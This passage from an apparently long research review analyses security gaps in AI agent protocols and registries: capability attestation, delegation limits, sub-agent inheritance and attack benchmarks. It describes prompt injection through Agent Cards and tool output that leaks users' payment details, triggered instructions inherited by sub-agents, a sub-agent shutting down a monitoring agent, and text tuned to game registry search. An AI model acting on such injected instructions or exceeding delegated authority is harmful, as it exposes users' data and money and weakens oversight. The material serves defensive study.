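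Metere ran this comparison 27,000 times with different numbers of files, agents and rounds. A fifth of the runs were clean, and each of the others contained one of four planted faults, such as a change made outside the approval system or a forged log entry. The comparison raised no false alarms and missed no faults. However, each planted fault creates exactly the kind of mismatch that the comparison looks for, which makes the result less impressive.

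In a second evaluation, models from ten families wrote 4,816 attacks and 4,908 legitimate requests. The basic system caught 76.3% of the attacks without blocking any legitimate requests. Adding a behaviour monitor raised the catch rate to 80.2% but also blocked 0.6% of legitimate requests. Metere attributes the misses to botched attacks and reports that the system caught every attack that contained a real fault.

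Metere acknowledges that the comparison can't detect harmful content in a file that the agent had permission to change, or data that the agent reads and secretly sends elsewhere. The comparison also doesn't measure competence, so a fare-search skill that always returned the most expensive flight would pass.

Zhou's scheme checks whether an agent's skills have changed since it was approved. The agent's certificate contains a hash of its complete skill list. Each entry in the list has an identifier, a version, a set of permissions and a hash of the tool itself. Before granting access, a verifier recomputes the hash from the agent's current list and refuses if the two hashes differ. For example, an agent approved for writing and testing code might add a web browser from a plugin marketplace. An ordinary login would still work, but the hash would no longer match, and a person or organisation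 would have to authorise the new list.

The basic version of this check takes 97 microseconds. Zhou also tested the wider framework, which adds replay checks and a tamper-evident log, on chains of 5 to 20 agents. The framework detected all seven attack scenarios as they happened, with no false alarms.

The hash is weaker for closed-source tools, where it covers only the public name, version and interface. The travel firm could replace all the code behind its fare search without changing the hash. Swapping the model is also hard to detect, because the certificate only names the model and its version. A verifier would need special hardware or replay checks, and replay works better for some models than for others. Across nine models, Zhou found a 5.8-fold difference in how consistently they reproduced their own outputs. A matching hash also shows only that the list is the one somebody approved,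 so an agent that was incompetent when it was approved will keep passing.

### Can an agent in InterSAGE advertise what it lacks?

The boldest claim comes from Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, who propose a set of protocols for identity, discovery, delegation and audit. Under these protocols, they write, "an agent cannot advertise capabilities it does not possess". Each skill or tool that an agent advertises needs a signed credential, and a caller checks four things before dealing with the agent:

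- The skill's distributor or the tool's operator really signed the credential.
- The credential names this agent and not another one.
- The permissions that the skill needs fall within the agent's own maximum permissions.
- The credential is still valid.

The flight agent claims to search every European airline but covers only one. Its developer also wrote the fare-search skill and therefore signs the credential. The credential names the right agent, lists network access as the only permission needed and is a week old, so it passes all four checks even though nobody has run a search to test the claim. A central registry can also endorse credentials, but this is optional.

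The claim holds in a narrower sense. An agent can't use another agent's credentials, or present one for a tool unless the tool's operator has authorised it. This would stop an impostor from copying a well-known travel firm's credentials. But credentials establish which tools an agent may use, not how well it uses them, and Zou and colleagues exclude the correctness of an agent's reasoning from the protocol's scope.

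InterSAGE also lets callers search for agents by descriptive tags, such as "legal-review". These tags grant no permissions, but they come from an open vocabulary, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the tags could become misleading. An agent can therefore still get onto a caller's shortlist with tags that exaggerate its abilities.

The protocols' guarantees hold only if the central registry is honest and the software holding each agent's private key is intact. Zou and colleagues present only a design, and leave formal verification, performance measurements and attack tests to later work.

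### Admission tests for skill registries

Measuring competence requires testing what the agent or skill actually does. *TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes a registry that checks claims against explicit conditions and anchors the receipts on a blockchain. Anchoring makes a receipt hard to alter, but it doesn't improve the test behind it.

Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Skillsets on the Chain*, built a prototype registry that checks whether a skill's description matches the skill itself. It correctly classified all 50 AI models in their test, 40 honest and 10 adversarial. By the same formula as for challenges, catching all ten adversarial models is still compatible with missing up to 26% of similar attacks. On 1,478 features of 171 skills from ClawHub, a public registry, the prototype was 83.9% accurate.

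A registry also has to deal with authors who resubmit rejected skills. Suppose its test wrongly admits a useless skill 2.7% of the time. If the author submits the skill 20 times, the challenge formula gives a probability of $1-(1-0.027)^{20}$, or about 42%, that it is admitted at least once. Chettupalli and Dingari (2026), in *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, measured 42.4% in a simulation of this situation.

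One proposed remedy is a single error budget shared by all versions of a skill. With a total budget of 5%, the first attempt is allowed an error rate of 2.2%, the second 0.7%, and each later attempt less, so that the sum stays within 5%. In the simulation, a useless skill submitted 20 times under this budget passed only 2.4% of the time.

The exam compares an agent's performance on the same tasks with and without the skill. To keep the tasks secret, the registry first records a hash of the skill, then commits to the exam's rules and a secret number. The tasks are later determined by combining that number with a public random value generated after the commitment. This prevents the skill's author from tailoring it to the tasks and the registry from choosing tasks that suit a particular skill.

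A registry will want to stop an exam once the answer looks clear, but stopping early can produce false results. When Chettupalli and Dingari rechecked an ordinary significance test after every task, it admitted between 20% and 34.5% of useless skills, rather than the intended 5%. They use a betting test instead. The registry starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets part of it on each task that the skill will help. If the skill is useless, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20, no matter when the registry stops. If the money reaches 20 units, the skill passes at the 5% level. A stricter level requires a higher total.

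The test without the skill also has to be run on the current model. In one simulation, the results without the skill came from a stored run, and the model had since improved. Every statistical method tried, including the betting test, then accepted a useless skill at least 65% of the time.

Chettupalli and Dingari also ran live exams with two models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The two skills they had written to help were admitted, after 28 and 52 tasks with Haiku. A skill containing the answers to public practice tasks failed because the exam used new tasks. Three published skills, for news style, academic references and software commit messages, passed with both models. Three published maths skills failed on questions from a Google DeepMind generator, and each lowered both models' scores.

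One placebo also passed, because it raised the pass rate of both models even though it contained only general advice on news writing and none of the rules the exam graded. Chettupalli and Dingari don't count this as an error, because the exam measures whether a text helps, not why.

Such exams need more data than existing benchmarks provide. Chettupalli and Dingari estimate that certifying a typical helpful skill takes 56 tasks, or 135 if the registry also controls errors across a library of 87 skills. The benchmark they reanalysed has 18 paired results per skill.

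This proposal comes closest to testing competence, but its scope is narrow. A pass means only that a skill helped one agent, as its provider ran it during the exam, on tasks that a program can mark. The claim "finds the cheapest fare on any European airline" would be hard to test this way, because the registry would need to know the cheapest fare itself. Behavior set off by a rare trigger would barely affect the pass rate. A pass also doesn't show that a skill is safe, since a security scan of the 87 skills found no link between how much a skill helped and how risky it was.

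Anyone can recompute the registry's decision from the published transcripts, but the transcripts don't prove which model produced them. The limit on resubmission also works only if the registry can detect a resubmitted skill, which it does by comparing authors' keys, task types and the skills themselves. An author who uses a new identity for each attempt and changes the skill enough to hide the connection gets a new error budget every time. A registry that tests capability claims therefore has to check identities too.

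## What protocol specifications and framework code leave unchecked

The protocols an agent uses partly determine whether anyone checks its identity, skills and limits. In a protocol specification, "MUST" marks a requirement, "SHOULD" a recommendation that developers can set aside for good reason, and "MAY" an option. If the protocol has no rule about a check, whether it happens depends on the framework, the library of ready-made code that a developer uses to build an agent. If the framework doesn't include the check either, the developer decides whether to add it.

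### Turning prose into a checkable model

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, looked for missing checks in five protocols: MCP, A2A, the Agent Negotiation Protocol (ANP), the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) and the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents. They extracted every clause that affects safety or authority, and recorded whom it binds and how strongly. For MCP, they found 37 such clauses in eight documents. Where documents conflicted, they recorded an ambiguity instead of choosing between them.

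They then turned the clauses into a model in TLA+, a language that describes a system as a set of states and the steps between them. The model has three kinds of steps. Protocol actions are steps the specification allows, such as handing over a task. Environment actions are events that need no attacker, such as a token expiring. Adversary actions include forging an Agent Card or injecting text into a tool's output. If a sequence of steps ends in a failure, these labels show whether it required an attacker or could happen in ordinary use.

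A model checker then searches these states for one that breaks an invariant, a condition that should always hold. Zheng and Zhang wrote eleven invariants and checked each one separately, because the checker stops at the first violation it finds. Three of them concern identity, capability claims and delegation:

- **Identity:** no action succeeds for a party that hasn't authenticated itself.
- **Capability attestation:** a list of tools or skills is cryptographically bound to the agent that declares it, and recipients reject forged lists.
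- **Delegation:** $D(a,b) \subseteq C(a)$ for any two different agents, where $D(a,b)$ is the authority that $a$ passes to $b$, and $C(a)$ is the authority that $a$ originally held.

Suppose the orchestrator is allowed to search fares and make payments, while the flight agent is at first allowed only to search fares. The orchestrator lends the flight agent its right to pay, and the flight agent passes that right to a third agent. This breaks the delegation invariant, because the flight agent didn't originally have the right to pay. As written, the invariant is stricter than the attenuation rule, which would allow the second handover as long as the third agent received no more rights than the flight agent held at the time. Some violations of the invariant could therefore be handovers that the user would have accepted.

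For each violation, the checker outputs the steps that led to it. Zheng and Zhang translated those steps into calls to real software to see whether the flaw exists outside the model. They ran 42 such tests on reference libraries and servers.

### Broken rules and missing rules

Zheng and Zhang report 33 violations in a matrix of five protocols and eleven principles. They mention only seven checked principles for ACP, which failed four of them, so the failure rate isn't quite 33 in 55. The meaning of a violation also depends on whether the specification contained the requirement.

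| Status of the requirement | Example | Meaning of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | MCP servers must sanitise tool output | Someone has broken the protocol's own rule |
| Recommended | MCP servers should make tokens expire | The system is weaker than the protocol advises |
| Absent, but proposed by Zheng and Zhang | A2A agents must not widen the authority they pass on | The protocol lacks a rule that Zheng and Zhang think it needs |
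| Absent because the protocol barely covers the area | ANP should define how a session starts, pauses and ends | Part of the design is missing |

Capability attestation in MCP and the delegation limit in A2A both belong in the third row. A developer can follow either specification fully and still accept a forged list of tools or pass on too much authority. A2A arguably leaves authorisation to the agent's developer on purpose, which is reasonable only if developers implement it.

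Even the mandatory example is debatable. Zheng and Zhang found that MCP's reference library doesn't sanitise tool output, but the rule applies to servers rather than the library, and a server's developer could add a filter. It's also unclear what full compliance would involve, because no known filter reliably catches injected instructions.

The models are small, with two or three agents and two permissions. A violation in a small model is still a valid counterexample, but an invariant that holds for three agents might fail for ten. Zheng and Zhang are withholding the detailed traces and the results on live software until their disclosure process with vendors ends, so outsiders can't yet check the individual findings. They cite the first version of MCP, from November 2024, although they also discuss login rules added in March 2025. Some of the gaps may have been out of date when the paper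 appeared.

### Joining two protocols

The assistant in the flight example might read fares from an MCP server and then delegate payment to another agent over A2A. Zheng and Zhang call such a program a bridge and modelled five ways to join protocols through one. Of 21 invariants for these joined systems, 20 failed.

In the MCP and A2A case, the fare server returns a result that contains an injected instruction. The result is valid under MCP, so the bridge accepts it and passes the text to its model. The model follows the instruction and sends the payment agent a message giving it more authority than the user granted. That message is valid under A2A, which has no rule for comparing the new grant with the original one. Neither specification covers what a bridge does, so the bridge's decision may not appear in either protocol's logs.

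Zheng and Zhang write that no analysis of a single protocol could have found any of the 20 violations. That seems too strong for this case, since A2A alone fails the delegation invariant. The joined model adds a way for someone without access to the A2A side to exploit the gap.

Joining protocols can also remove a safeguard. If one protocol requires the user's consent for a payment and the other doesn't, a bridge between them can send the payment through the second without asking the user. In a chain of MCP servers, the client connects to one server, which forwards requests to another that the client never chose, and can forward credentials with them. These chains had the worst results, failing all five of their invariants.

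The figure of 20 in 21 is best read as a count of missing rules. The modellers assume that an attacker can compromise the bridge, and find that the specifications do nothing to contain the damage. Macaroons with a spending limit would contain some of it, but neither protocol requires them.

### Impersonation at discovery and in a running session

*Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) compares A2A, ACP and CORAL on fourteen weaknesses. One is spoofing at discovery, where an attacker forges the data agents use to find each other. The paper rates A2A as vulnerable because it doesn't require publishers to sign Agent Cards. ACP is partly protected because it supports but doesn't require signatures on its equivalent of the card. CORAL uses a blockchain for identities and payments. Registration on the blockchain protects payments and contracts,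 but ordinary messages use a separate channel.

The researchers then attacked CORAL's official server to test whether that channel checked identities. In all 50 trials, the server admitted a client using an invented agent name that didn't belong to the session, and the client could read the session's traffic. In another test, a client with a valid session number got in every time despite presenting an invalid secret key. The attacker didn't need to forge a blockchain identity, because the server didn't check the agent's name against the session's list of members. These attacks took place after discovery, so they don't show that CORAL's blockchain identities can be forged.

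The same server rejected every altered or replayed message and never leaked personal data from one session to another. These protections were of limited use against an eavesdropper the server had already admitted to the session.

The evidence on the other two protocols is weaker. Louck and colleagues tested ACP on their own simulation, which they deliberately set to verify only some signatures. Altered and replayed messages got through, which shows the danger of leaving an optional protection off but is little evidence about ACP with full verification. They rated A2A from earlier papers, without attacking it. Their overall exposure scores (12 for A2A, 9 for ACP and 7 for CORAL) therefore aren't directly comparable.

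### Permission to use a tool is not permission for every use

Frameworks usually let a developer choose which tools an agent can call. Mellafe Zuvic (2026) argues in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* that developers too easily treat this as permission for any call the agent makes with those tools. A payment agent may need a refund tool, but having the tool doesn't mean it is allowed to refund a particular amount to a particular account. Checking the format of the request doesn't establish this either, because an attacker's account number has the same format as a customer's.

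Mellafe Zuvic audited specific versions of the public code of two general frameworks, LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payments company Stripe. After a model has picked a tool and filled in the details of the call, none of the three by default checks those details against a policy and refuses the call if the check fails.

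LangChain looks up the tool's name, usually validates the form of the input and runs the tool. Developers can add a human approval step, but there is none by default. LlamaIndex works in much the same way, and if the model names a tool that doesn't exist, it reports this to the model. Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions and supports keys with restricted rights. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, customer and redirect URL as the model wrote them. Stripe's remote servers may run further checks, which the audit didn't cover.

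To confirm the gap, Mellafe Zuvic connected LangChain to a simulated merchant and supplied a fixed model output with an instruction to redirect the merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's default code made the change, as did LlamaIndex's in a companion test. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't call this a vulnerability in the frameworks, because they leave authorisation to the developer. In the flight example, a developer who gives the payment agent a payment tool and adds nothing else has not enforced the 600-euro limit.

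The proposed remedy, ScopeGate, is a small program between the model and its tools. It refuses a call unless the tool is on an approved list, the restricted details have approved values and the amount is below a limit. Some actions also need an identifier that prevents accidental repeats. The approved values must come from outside the model so that a prompt injection can't add the attacker's account to them.

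ScopeGate refused the payout change, all 48 handwritten attempts to evade it, and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that was given the reason for each refusal. It allowed all ten harmless calls in a control test. An earlier version of this simple check contained a serious mistake. It accepted a payment whose amount was "NaN", the value computers use for "not a number", because NaN is never greater than a ceiling.

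Reading code can't show how often attackers exploit a gap. Many developers may have added their own checks, and an attacker still has to get the model to make the call. Mellafe Zuvic's companion benchmark tested how often 27 models would attempt an unauthorised action when injected text presented it as part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, and fifteen flagship models in 19%. Individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. The trials ran in a sandbox with attack texts written by one author, so they don't measure how often attacks occur.

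### What a new sub-agent inherits

An agent can also create a sub-agent inside its own framework, where no protocol between organisations governs the handover. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) examines this in three open-source frameworks, OpenClaw, Hermes and Agent Zero. It assumes that an attacker has already compromised one agent and examines how far the damage can spread.

They propose that a sub-agent should receive only the memory selected for it and only the tools that its role requires. In addition, only its direct parent or the main agent should be able to shut it down. If $b$ is a sub-agent with role $\rho(b)$, and $\tau(\rho(b))$ is the set of tools allowed for that role, the rule for tools is

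$$\mathrm{Access}(b) \subseteq \tau(\rho(b)).$$

A sub-agent with every tool its parent has satisfies the attenuation rule, but it may have far more tools than its job requires.

Cai and colleagues demonstrated four problems on OpenClaw. They kept most of the default settings but switched on command-line access, which makes a compromised agent more dangerous.

If a framework copies an agent's full memory at every handover, an instruction injected into the main agent reaches all its descendants. In one test, the main agent received an instruction to read out a certain file whenever a user typed "popcorn", and then created a sub-agent to tell jokes about history. Nobody gave the sub-agent the popcorn rule, but it read out the file when a user typed the word.

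A sub-agent whose starting instructions didn't involve running programs still ran one disguised as a music file and set it to start whenever the user logged in. The framework didn't block either step or ask for confirmation.

**Stale state.** In a demonstration by Cai and colleagues, the main agent checked that a file contained the word "SAFE" and recorded it as verified. Another agent changed the word to "COMPROMISED", but the record stayed the same. Cai and colleagues also argue that a sub-agent will keep an injected instruction after its parent has deleted it, but the demonstration does not show this. Stale state can cause a constraint bypass without an attacker. If the user lowers her limit from 600 to 500 euros after the assistant has created a booking sub-agent, the sub-agent may keep using the old limit.

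**Power to terminate.** A sub-agent that reported bitcoin prices shut down another that was tracking them, solely because it received a message instructing it to. The main agent had created both, so neither should have had power over the other. An attacker could use the same gap to stop an agent that monitors the other agents.

All four problems also appeared with five other models, from MiniMax, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI. This supports the view that the fault lies mainly in the framework. Cai and colleagues don't report success rates, so the tests show that the attacks can work but not how reliably.

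Hermes and Agent Zero did better, mostly because they have fewer features. Their sub-agents carry out single tasks and start from a prompt written for the role, so they inherit less. They also lack the long-running sessions through which one sub-agent shut down another in OpenClaw. Hermes also asks the user to confirm some critical commands. But neither framework ties tools to roles or passes corrections to a sub-agent that is already working.

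Cai and colleagues suggest fixing each sub-agent's tools when its parent creates it, filtering memory by sensitivity labels, and keeping a shared log of withdrawn instructions that sub-agents check before acting. An agent would also need the parent's approval to shut down another agent's sub-agent. These are only designs, and the memory filter depends on accurate labels, which Cai and colleagues leave for later work.

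### Which gaps later versions have closed

Both protocols have changed considerably since their first releases. Most of the security changes concern identity and login.

| Date | Version | Main changes relevant to these gaps |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | MCP, second version | Adds login through OAuth |
| June 2025 | MCP, third version | Requires clients to state which server a token is for |
| March 2026 | A2A 1.0 | Supports signed Agent Cards and limits task lists to tasks the caller may see |
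| July 2026 | MCP, fifth version | Tightens checks on login servers and removes protocol-level sessions |

The June 2025 change closed a route to impersonation. According to the changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2025), it is meant to stop malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. A token issued for one server cannot be used at another, as long as the second server checks which server the token was issued for.

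A2A 1.0 only partly closes the gap at discovery. Microsoft (2026) presents signed cards as a way to verify identity cryptographically, but *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes that signatures are still optional. An orchestrator that accepts unsigned cards is as exposed to forged ones as it was before version 1.0.

The July 2026 version of MCP addresses mix-up attacks, in which a client that uses several login servers mistakes one for another and sends a login code to the attacker's server. Clients must now check the issuer's name in a login response if it's there, and must not reuse credentials with a different login server. But the changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026) only recommends that login servers include the name. The release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) says that a future version will expect clients to reject responses without it.

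The same version allows a server to ask the user for something only while it is handling a request from the user's client. This makes unsolicited prompts harder, although an injected instruction can still trigger the client's request.

MCP no longer has sessions, so Zheng and Zhang's complaint that it didn't revoke credentials when a session closed no longer applies in its original form. A server that needs to remember something, such as a shopping basket, now gives the model an identifier to include in later calls as an ordinary argument. The server has to check that the caller is entitled to use that basket. If it doesn't, a model that has read an attacker's text could supply someone else's identifier, and the frameworks Mellafe Zuvic audited wouldn't stop it by default.

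Record-keeping has improved but is still optional. MCP now documents a common format for trace identifiers, so an operator can follow one call from the user's application through the MCP server to the services behind it. The project is phasing out MCP's own logging feature in favour of outside tools. Zheng and Zhang's audit principle calls for a record of every operation, but the common format doesn't require anyone to keep one.

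A new specification also doesn't update the agents already in use. *The A2A 1.0 Milestone* points out that version 1.0 applies to the specification and not to the libraries built on it, and that different teams upgrade their agents at different times. For a while, a delegation chain may contain agents that follow different rules.

The largest remaining gap in both protocols is the lack of a limit on delegated authority. A2A still leaves authorisation to whoever builds the agent, and the July changes to MCP do not require a sub-agent to receive less authority than its parent or a server to sign its list of tools. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap of 16 November acknowledges that MCP's authorisation assumes a person at a browser, whereas the caller is increasingly an agent that may create sub-agents needing narrower authority. The project plans to standardise agent identity and delegation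 using OAuth Token Exchange, and to finish its rules for tying tokens to their holders' keys. It has moved the next release from December 2026 to 30 March 2027. Token Exchange leaves narrowing optional, so adopting it will not close the gap unless MCP itself requires narrowing.

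## Attack experiments at the stage where an agent is chosen

A2A leaves each orchestrator to decide which Agent Cards to believe, and researchers have tested how easily an attacker can influence that decision. Their experiments use four attack mechanisms, and a defence against one often does not protect against the others.

- A lookalike card copies a trusted agent's card with small changes. If the travel firm signs its cards and the orchestrator knows the firm's key, the orchestrator can reject the copy.
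- An exaggerated card makes a real agent sound better than it is, so a valid signature doesn't help.
- A card with embedded instructions carries a prompt injection. It can do harm even if the orchestrator gives the task to a different agent.
- A concealing card leaves out something that the agent does. Everything on the card may be true, so nobody can find the problem by reading it.

### The A2ASecBench test system

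A2ASecBench, which Li and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tests lookalike and concealing cards along with four attacks on running tasks. The test system comes from the A2A project's official sample code. A user talks to a front end, which calls an orchestrator, and the orchestrator delegates to three remote agents over A2A. The orchestrator and the remote agents all run on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Li and colleagues changed the prompts, tools and cards to create versions for travel, healthcare and finance. In the travel version, the remote agents search for flights, hotels and restaurants.

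Each domain has 100 test cases for every attack except capability cloaking, which reuses the domain's 100 harmless tasks. A language model wrote the attack cases from a description of the attack and the domain.

| Attack | What the attacker does | What counts as success | Success rate | Success rate with a guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Card spoofing | Publishes near-copies of a genuine card | The orchestrator fails to pick out the genuine card | 82–83% | Not tested |
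| Capability cloaking | Registers an agent with functions that its card omits | The system stays unaware of the agent | 100% | Not tested |
| Half-open task flooding | Sends many incomplete requests, so that tasks wait for input and occupy slots | Waiting tasks pass a threshold and disrupt the service | 100% | 85–91% |
| Cycle overflow | Asks for two results that each depend on the other | The agents keep refining until time runs out | 100% | 66–73% |
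| Agent-side request forgery | Gives a remote agent a file address inside that agent's own network | A planted marker string comes back | 100% | 23–48% |
| Artifact-triggered script injection | Returns a document that contains a script | The document reaches the client with its marker string | 100% | 91–94% |

The success criteria vary in strictness. Script injection counts as successful if the document arrives, so the 100% success rate doesn't show that anyone's browser ran the script.

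### Lookalike cards compared with guessing

The 82% figure for lookalike cards needs to be compared with the failure rate of a random choice. The formal criterion described earlier involves one genuine card and ten altered copies, but the published prompt shows ten cards in total and asks for the number of one card. The appendix lists nine ways to alter a card, which suggests that the prompt shows one genuine card and nine copies.

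An agent that picks at random from one genuine card and $k$ copies misses the genuine card with probability $k/(k+1)$, which is 90% for nine copies and 91% for ten. The models found the genuine card in about 18% of trials, roughly twice as often as they would have by guessing.

A second experiment varied the number of copies:

| Altered copies | Attack success rate | Failure rate of a random choice |
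|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% |
| 5 | 87% | 83% |
| 7 | 95% | 88% |

Li and colleagues conclude that even a few extra copies make discovery fail almost every time. But guessing would produce about two thirds of the rise in the failure rate from 76% to 95%. The 95% is also hard to reconcile with the main test, where more copies led to fewer failures. In a separate ranking test with ten copies, a fake came first 99% of the time. A model can do worse than guessing if some copies look better than the original, perhaps because they have a higher version number.

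The prompt also gave the models little reason to look for fakes. It asked for a card that could do the task, and all ten cards listed essentially the same skills. A stricter prompt warns about near-copies and tells the agent to reject any card without both a valid signature and an encrypted address. But the template for genuine cards has neither, so an agent that followed this prompt literally would have to reject the genuine card too.

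Most of the copies wouldn't divert a task, because only one of the nine alterations changes the network address. Some of the others swap a letter for a similar one from another alphabet, while others change a version number or a technical setting. An orchestrator that chose a copy with a new version number would still contact the genuine agent. If the wrong choices were spread evenly across the nine kinds of copy, about 9% of trials would have sent the task to another address.

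A short program could probably solve this test perfectly. If each copy changes one field, only the genuine card matches the majority on every field. This method would fail if an attacker published ten copies with the same change, but a check against the firm's known key would still work. The experiment suggests that these models don't reliably notice small alterations. It provides little evidence about how often lookalike cards would succeed against an orchestrator that checks signatures.

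### What the 100% for concealed functions means

To test capability cloaking, Li and colleagues put one dishonest agent into an otherwise honest system and ran the harmless tasks. They counted the attack as successful if the system failed to detect the agent, and it succeeded in every trial. Task scores fell by 20% in travel (from 0.853 to 0.682), 32% in healthcare (from 0.872 to 0.595) and 22% in finance (from 0.962 to 0.749). These losses are about what one would expect if one agent in three returned useless results.

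The system they describe has no component that compares an agent's behaviour with its card. The 100% figure is therefore probably due to the lack of any check, rather than to the dishonest agent getting past one.

The agent also did little to conceal its behavior. Its published instructions tell it to invent all data, multiply every number by a factor between 100 and 1,000, and label each reply as fabricated. An attentive orchestrator could have noticed this, so the result does show a weakness in the sample system. But the experiment is a poor test of concealed attacks. If a flight agent found a good fare and secretly copied the traveler's passport, the task score would not reflect the harm.

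### Attacks that the orchestrator relays

Request forgery and script injection both use the orchestrator as a relay. In request forgery, a malicious user asks for a file at an address inside a remote agent's private network. The orchestrator forwards the request, and the remote agent opens the file with its own access rights and sends the contents back to the user. In script injection, a malicious remote agent returns a document containing a script, and the orchestrator passes the document to the user's browser.

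Li and colleagues call the orchestrator a confused deputy in both cases. In request forgery, the term fits the remote agent better, because the attacker exploits the remote agent's authority. They recommend instructing the orchestrator to refuse internal addresses and strip out scripts, but they don't report testing this, and such instructions would work only if the model followed them.

They tested NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a filter for language-model applications, on the four attacks that don't involve Agent Cards. It helped most against request forgery, where an internal address is an obvious warning sign. It did little against task flooding, probably because an incomplete request, such as one for a cheap hotel without dates, looks ordinary. A limit on the number of waiting tasks per user would be a more natural remedy.

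The filter sat between the user and the front end, so it couldn't inspect Agent Cards, which pass between the orchestrator and the remote agents. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a filter that could inspect the cards would catch lookalikes. Li and colleagues also don't report how many harmless requests the filter blocked.

The attacks also worked on other systems. Three attacks (cycle overflow, request forgery and script injection) succeeded every time in a system built with LangGraph. The others didn't apply, because LangGraph has no agent discovery and doesn't expose tasks that are waiting for input. On the Agent Network Protocol, which has its own equivalent of the Agent Card, lookalikes succeeded in 98% of trials and the other five attacks succeeded in every trial. These results suggest that the weaknesses aren't peculiar to A2A, although the 98% is again close to what guessing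 would produce.

### Demonstrations of exaggeration and embedded instructions

A2ASecBench doesn't cover cards with exaggerated claims or instructions, but two security companies have demonstrated them. *Agent In the Middle*, from LevelBlue's SpiderLabs team, describes a hypothetical attacker who has broken into one agent and wants to see all the tasks the orchestrator hands out, including those meant for other agents.

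The tester built an orchestrator and four dummy agents: one that repeated text, one for weather, one for currency conversion and a rogue. The rogue's card said that it could do everything well and should always get the job. When the tester asked for the value of a pound in dollars, the orchestrator chose the rogue. In its written reasoning, the orchestrator identified the currency agent as the direct match but favoured the rogue because of its versatility and the instruction on its card.

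Because this demonstration combines exaggeration with an embedded instruction, it can't show whether the exaggeration alone would have worked. LevelBlue doesn't name the model and reports only one run, which proves that the attack is possible but not that it is reliable.

Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* describes a purer case of embedded instructions, in a simulated hotel booking. The attack has five steps:

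1. The orchestrator downloads and stores the cards of all its remote agents. One description contains hidden instructions.
2. A user asks for a hotel and supplies a name, travel dates and payment card details.
3. The orchestrator puts the request, all the stored cards and a list of its own tools into one prompt, and asks the model for a plan.
4. The model's plan begins by sending the whole booking request to the attacker's address, and only then delegates the booking as usual.
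5. The orchestrator carries out both steps, because each uses a tool that it is allowed to use.

The user may get the hotel room and never notice anything wrong. Since every stored card goes into the prompt, a malicious card could in principle have this effect even when the orchestrator delegates the job to another agent. The attack also requires the orchestrator to have a tool that can send data to any address. If the tool were limited to approved addresses, the model could still follow the instruction, but the tool wouldn't send the data.

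Keysight shows recorded network traffic for each stage but reports no success rate and names no model. It also sells a product that simulates this attack, which gives it a reason to publicise the threat.

In *Agent card poisoning* (2026), Deshmukh, Rajurkar and Mamidwar studied manipulated agent cards under controlled conditions. According to Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, the paper shows that these cards can redirect an orchestrator to an attacker's address and compares ways of detecting them. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues' own experiments measure whether a detector spots a manipulated card, not how often an orchestrator would act on one.

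### How much praise is worth

Larger experiments on tools and skills give a better idea of what wording alone can do. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) required two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, to choose one of two tool listings for a given request. Wang fixed the hypotheses and analysis in advance and ran every trial with the listings in both orders.

Praise from all four categories tested (superlatives, popularity, expert endorsement and promises of happy users) raised a tool's share of choices by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini, though none of it contained a checkable claim. Adding a verifiable specification helped only about as much as adding one superlative, so an honest provider gained little from being specific.

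Neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, however much praise it carried. But with praise, both models more often chose a tool whose numerical limit was too small for the task. The rate rose from 16% of trials to 51% for nano, and from 0% to 21% for mini. Nano's worst case was a 300-megabyte file, for which it chose a tool limited to 5 megabytes in 80% of trials. These breakdowns by type of limit weren't part of the original plan, and they rest on a handful of applications.

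The listings in these trials stated their limits truthfully. A dishonest flight agent would claim to cover every airline, so its listing would contain no stated limit for the model to notice. The results are arguably a lower bound on how effective exaggeration can be.

Position in the list mattered even more than praise. When the two listings were identical, both models chose the first about 86% of the time. In an earlier exploratory study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the second. A registry's sort order is therefore valuable to an attacker, and researchers who don't vary the order in their experiments can mistake a position effect for an effect of the wording.

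Putting limits in separate fields and removing the sales text raised nano's rate of correct choices on numerical limits from 49% to 88%. A warning in the system prompt that some tools were commercial partners affected only one of five models. Wang treats the preregistered results as provisional until independent raters finish checking the praise phrases.

Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, found a similar effect with 100 real skills from the ClawHub registry. They added one sentence to a skill's description and offered an agent the original alongside the altered version, which did exactly the same thing. Over 2,000 trials per model, agents using GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B chose the altered version 77.6% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. Exaggerating the skill's abilities and using directive language worked best, but claims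 of recent maintenance or good security also helped.

### Getting onto the shortlist

In a large registry, an agent can be chosen for a task only if the search finds it. Many registries convert the request and each description into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and rank descriptions by how close they are to the request. Saha and colleagues appended a short string of optimised text to each skill's file to bring the file's numbers closer to those of a search term such as "travel".

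With an OpenAI search model, the altered skills reached the top ten in 80% of cases when ranked against the 20 leading skills in their category. A typical skill from that group would rank that high about half the time. When the researchers optimised the text on a different search model, using only its scores, the altered skills' success rate was about 50%. An attacker who could query the registry's own search would therefore do much better.

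ClawHub also rewards popularity. Saha and colleagues modelled its score for a skill $s$ and a query $q$ as

$$S(s,q) = S_{\mathrm{lex}}(s,q) + S_{\mathrm{vec}}(s,q) + 0.08\,\log(1+\text{downloads}),$$

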